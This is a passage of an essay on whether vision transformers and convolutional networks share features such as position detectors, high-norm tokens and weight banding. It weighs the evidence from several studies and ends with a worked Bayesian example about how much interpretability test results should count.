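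Even with the same images, the comparison between architectures may not be entirely fair, because a collection large enough for a ResNet may be too small for a large ViT, as Raghu and colleagues found with ImageNet. The researcher should therefore check that each network has learned its task well before attributing a missing feature to its architecture.

### Position detectors and the patch grid

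Some ViT features seem to come from the architecture. The clearest are position detectors, which respond to a place in the image largely regardless of what is there. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found them automatically, by measuring the mutual information between a feature's activity and the position of a patch:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

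Here $T$ is the number of patches, $f_p$ is how often the feature is active at position $p$, and $f$ is how often it is active overall. A feature that is equally active everywhere scores zero. The researchers counted a feature as a position detector if it scored above 0.05 and reported that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

With natural logarithms, a feature that always fires in one row of a 14 by 14 grid and nowhere else scores 0.26. A feature that always fires in exactly one patch scores only 0.03 because it is inactive almost everywhere, so it would miss the threshold despite being a perfect position detector. The study describes some of its position detectors as specific to patches, so these presumably fire in neighbouring patches too.

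A more important problem is that photographs have a typical layout. Suppose that a sky detector fires in 40% of patches in the top half of photographs and 5% in the bottom half. Its score would be about 0.10, twice the threshold, even if its response did not depend on position. Turning the photographs upside down would distinguish a position detector, which would keep firing in the same place, from a sky detector, which would now fire mostly at the bottom. Another test is to swap the position embeddings of the top and bottom rows without changing the picture, which should move a position detector's response but not a sky detector's.

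In the supervised ViT, early position detectors tended to prefer particular rows, columns or patches, while later ones had more diffuse preferences. Together they covered the whole grid. The researchers also show positional features from CLIP and DINOv2, using a method from research on language models, which also have position-sensitive units. Because such features recur in models trained with labels, captions, images alone or text, they are unlikely to depend on the training objective or on photographs. The obvious common cause is that all these transformers receive information about position, which attention would not otherwise use.

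The study also traced a circuit for L3#509, a feature that fires on the left side of objects. Sharp position detectors in the first layer, such as L0#80 and L0#169, combine into a broader one, L1#239, which, with other features, contributes to L3#509. This suggests that the model uses position to represent how objects are laid out. But part of the circuit runs through activity that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the graph averages over patches, which is a particular problem for a circuit about position.

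As with the orientation of curves, separate position detectors may be pieces of a continuous representation. Fel and colleagues found that information about position in DINOv2 shrinks towards about two dimensions in later layers. Two dimensions are enough to store a row and a column, and an SAE could divide that plane into many regions.

Corners are common in photographs, so the images can explain why a network would learn the L-shaped corner detector L0#5. But the detector fails when a corner crosses the border between patches, which the images can't explain because nothing in the scene changes there. The architecture therefore explains this failure better than it explains why the detector exists. Training ViTs with different patch sizes would test this, because the positions where the detector fails should move with the patch grid.

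### High-norm tokens and registers

Many ViTs produce a few tokens with unusually long activation vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They tended to form in plain background patches that looked like their neighbours.

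High-norm tokens seem to lose information about their own patch and store information about the whole image. A linear classifier could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. Accuracy at recognizing types of aircraft was 79.1% from one high-norm token and 17.1% from one ordinary token. On ImageNet the difference was much smaller, with 69.0% accuracy from a high-norm token and 65.8% from an ordinary one.

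Darcet and colleagues then trained models with extra blank tokens, called registers, that the network could use for this purpose. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared whether the models were trained on labels, captions or images alone. This is a much cleaner test of architecture than comparing a ViT with a ResNet, because each pair of models, with and without registers, had the same training data and objective and differed only in a few tokens.

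*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high-norm tokens in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to a small group of MLP neurons. Fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 were consistently very active in those tokens. Changing where such neurons were active moved the high norms to any chosen patch, or to an extra token that was absent during training. Silencing the neurons lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs this activity somewhere. DINOv2 gave similar results.

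The patches that activate these neurons most would be mostly plain background, so an annotator could mistake the neurons for background detectors when their main effect is to create a place for storing information. The neurons could also disrupt the tests with drawn stimuli, where most of the image is plain background. Researchers should record high-norm tokens separately, particularly when they use a unit's highest activation anywhere in the image.

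The ViT architecture doesn't always produce high-norm tokens. The original DINO model has none, and Darcet and colleagues couldn't fully determine which aspects of training cause them. Among DINOv2 models, they found these tokens only in the three largest sizes. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that size isn't the whole explanation. OpenCLIP's ViT-B had at least as many high-norm tokens as its much larger ViT-H, while DINOv2's ViT-B had none. A lack of spare tokens therefore seems to be only part of the cause.

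Baxevanakis and colleagues also examined Swin and PVT, two transformers that process images at several scales. Both had high-norm tokens, but the tokens had different roles. In Swin-S, they were better than ordinary tokens for reconstructing the patch's pixels. In PVT-b2, their position could be predicted from them with 100% accuracy, which could happen trivially if they always appeared in the same place. Finding high-norm tokens in two architectures is therefore weak evidence that the tokens do the same job in both.

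### Weight banding needs both pooling and photographs

*Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss et al., 2021) describes horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. The stripes mean that the neurons largely ignore horizontal position but are sensitive to relative vertical position. This pattern is particular to convolutional networks and depends on a small part of their architecture.

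AlexNet doesn't have weight banding. Unlike most later networks, it also has no global average pooling, which averages each neuron's responses over the whole image and so discards their locations. Petrov and colleagues suspected that banding preserves some information about vertical position before pooling removes it. To test this, they retrained networks without the global pooling step. The bands disappeared from a simplified network, InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not from VGG19.

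Retraining the networks on photographs rotated by 90 degrees rotated the bands too. Photographs usually have the sky at the top and the ground at the bottom, so height is useful for classifying them. Banding therefore depends on both the images and the architecture. Their contributions can't sensibly be expressed as percentages, because removing pooling can eliminate the bands, while rotating the images changes their direction.

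Most ViTs classify an image from the class token, and their patch tokens stay closely tied to their own locations even in the final layers. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs with global average pooling instead, the late patch tokens became much less tied to location. A difference between the late layers of a standard ViT and a ResNet may therefore be due more to pooling than to attention.

### Broad comparisons

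Comparing whole layers can show where to look for shared features. In 2021, Raghu and colleagues found that the lower half of a ResNet resembled the lowest quarter of a ViT, and the ResNet's upper half resembled roughly the next third of the ViT. The last third of the ViT was less similar to any part of the ResNet. The researchers suspected that those layers mainly process the class token, which the ResNet lacks.

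They also grouped the heads in a ViT's first layer by how far each one attends. Representations from the most local heads were the most similar to those in the ResNet's early layers, and the similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew. This suggests that ViTs and convolutional networks are similar partly because ViTs learn to process images locally.

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) describes earlier research showing that attention layers with several heads can perform like a convolutional layer. Finding a curve detector in a ViT would show that a network doesn't need built-in convolution to form one, but the ViT might have learned something close to convolution in the process. To test this, a researcher could check whether the curve circuit relies on heads that always attend to the same neighbouring positions.

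Newer comparisons vary greatly in how well they isolate the effect of architecture. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compares VGG19 with CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, a transformer trained to generate images. Each model was trained with a different objective, so a difference between VGG19 and the others could come from either the architecture or the objective. CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from much larger collections than ImageNet, although the paper says all four models were trained on ImageNet.

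*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses a better-controlled set of models. The set includes convolutional networks trained with and without labels, ViTs, and convolutional networks inspired by transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The main analysis uses the second-to-last layer and averages over a ViT's patches, so its results provide little evidence about early features such as curve detectors. But a researcher could run the tests for those features on the same models.

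In large collections of models, objective, training data, architecture and size are often correlated, as *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) acknowledges in its comparison of 64 vision models grouped by these attributes. If most of the models trained on captions are large ViTs, for example, it is hard to separate the effect of captions from that of size or attention.

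According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), Conwell and colleagues (2024) found that convolutional networks and ViTs with matched training predicted activity in the human visual system about equally well, and that the training objective and images had more influence than the architecture. This is consistent with Mahner and colleagues, who found no significant effect of architecture. However, Conwell and colleagues judged each model by its best layer for each brain region, and two networks can predict the same activity equally well with different features, so their result makes shared features more plausible but doesn't identify any.

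### Grades of universality

Researchers can mean quite different things when they call a feature universal. It helps to separate five claims:

| What is shared | What both networks must have | How a ViT could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Units that respond to the same property | Its "curve" units turn out to detect lines |
| Family | Units in one layer that together cover every orientation | It detects arches but not curves that open to the left |
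| Circuit | The same earlier features, combined in the same arrangement | It compares each patch with a template |
| Depth | The feature at a corresponding stage of processing | It detects small curves in the first layer |
| Organization | Related features gathered in corresponding parts | Its curve features are spread over every head |

These kinds of similarity don't form a single order. Networks must share a feature to share its family or circuit, but they could have the same feature at the same depth and build it differently. A feature can persist through many layers of a ViT, so the layer where it first appears is the most informative. The expected layer should come from a comparison like Raghu and colleagues'.

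The residual replacement study also treats the progression from colors and lines in early layers to objects in later ones as a sign of universality. Almost any network that builds complicated features from simple ones would show this progression, so it is weak evidence that two networks share particular features.

The definition of universality has also shifted. Olah and colleagues' version covers different tasks as well as different models. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes a hypothesis about networks trained on comparable data. If a network trained on tissue slides had no high-low frequency detectors, that would count against the broader version but not the narrower one, which assumes similar data. Researchers should say which version they are testing.

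### The case for natural images

The main argument that shared features reflect natural images starts with the first layer. As Olah and colleagues note, researchers widely accept that vision models trained on natural images learn Gabor filters there. If the statistics of photographs can produce the same first layer in many networks, they could plausibly produce the same features in the next few layers. Regardless of the network, curves in photographs often mark the outlines of objects, and a change from sharp to blurred texture often marks where an object ends and its background begins.

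Raghu and colleagues' work on dataset size fits this account. A ViT trained on 3% of their 300 million images had lower layers very similar to those of a ViT trained on the full set. The upper layers needed much more data, especially in larger models. The lower layers' representations may therefore depend on patterns so common that any large sample of photographs contains them.

Biology also offers some support. *Branch Specialization* notes that one type of stripe in the primate visual area V2 is sensitive to orientation or brightness, while another contains color-selective neurons, which resembles the split in AlexNet. In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes were struck that specialization could emerge without complex rules for each branch, since many neuroscientists would expect each brain area to need its own developmental mechanism. However,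 brains and networks could divide the work in similar ways for different reasons.

One objection to the argument is that the training images are less independent than they seem. DINOv2's training set deliberately overlaps with ImageNet, and almost all of the collections consist of photographs that people took, usually with the camera upright and the subject in focus. Weight banding shows that such habits can affect a network's weights. Features that these models share might reflect how people take photographs more than what the world looks like.

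Researchers also tend to find features they already know about. The residual replacement study annotated features of many kinds, but its two detailed case studies, on curves and positions, followed earlier discoveries in convolutional networks and language models. Even if every feature on it is real, a list of successful retests overstates how much the networks have in common, because nobody has an equally good list of ViT features to look for in InceptionV1. A fairer comparison would mix features from both networks, hide their source from the annotators, and count how many kinds of feature appear in each.

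Some tests could hardly have failed. A ViT receives a different position embedding for every patch, so it would be surprising if its position detectors together left part of the image uncovered. In several experiments, Baxevanakis and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as the top 2% in each model. A study that used only this definition would find high-norm tokens in every model, even one whose tokens all had about the same norm. The researchers also examined the full distributions and used a DINOv2 model without real outliers as a contrast.

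### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change our confidence in an explanation. Let $H$ be the claim that a network needs built-in convolution to develop curve detectors. For a test result $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\text{not }H)}.$$

The numbers in this example are invented. We start with a 50% probability that $H$ is true. If $H$ is true, the ViT has no curve detectors. If $H$ is false, there is an 80% chance that the ViT has them. The chance is below 100% because the ViT could lack them for another reason, such as too little training data.

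A strong test finds curve detectors in 90% of the ViTs that have them and in 2% of those that don't. If $H$ is false, the probability of a positive result is

$$0.8\times0.9 + 0.2\times0.02 = 0.724.$$

If $H$ is true, the probability is only 0.02. A positive result is therefore 36 times as likely if convolution isn't required, and the probability of $H$ falls from 50% to about 3%. The same calculation for two weaker tests gives:

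| Test | Finds the feature when present | Finds it when absent | Probability of $H$ after a positive | Probability of $H$ after a null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 2% | 3% | 78% |
| Misses most curve detectors | 20% | 2% | 11% | 54% |
| Accepts many line detectors | 95% | 60% | 41% | 77% |

The second test might use drawings of the wrong size or search only one layer. If it finds nothing, the probability of $H$ rises by just four percentage points, because the test would probably have found nothing even if the ViT had curve detectors. A positive result is still strong evidence against $H$, because the test rarely gives false positives. The third test would often give a positive result even if the ViT had no curve detectors, so a positive result barely counts against $H$.

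If the test were perfect, a positive result would rule out $H$, because one ViT with curve detectors would show that built-in convolution isn't necessary. A null result would still raise the probability of $H$ only to 83%, because this ViT might be one of the 20% that lack curve detectors for another reason. If the test can miss curve detectors, repeating it with the same drawings after a null result wouldn't help much, because whatever caused the first miss would probably cause another.

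The existing curve test in the supervised ViT has no reported control for straight lines, so its false-alarm rate is hard to estimate. Its positive result should therefore count as weaker evidence than a positive result from a test with that control.

Strong evidence of curve detectors in a ViT would also leave their cause unclear. They might form because of the natural world, because of the way people take photographs, or because they are useful to almost any network that processes images. All three explanations predict curve detectors in a ViT trained on photographs. Networks trained on tissue slides or scenes made of boxes could help separate the explanations, which make different predictions for those images.
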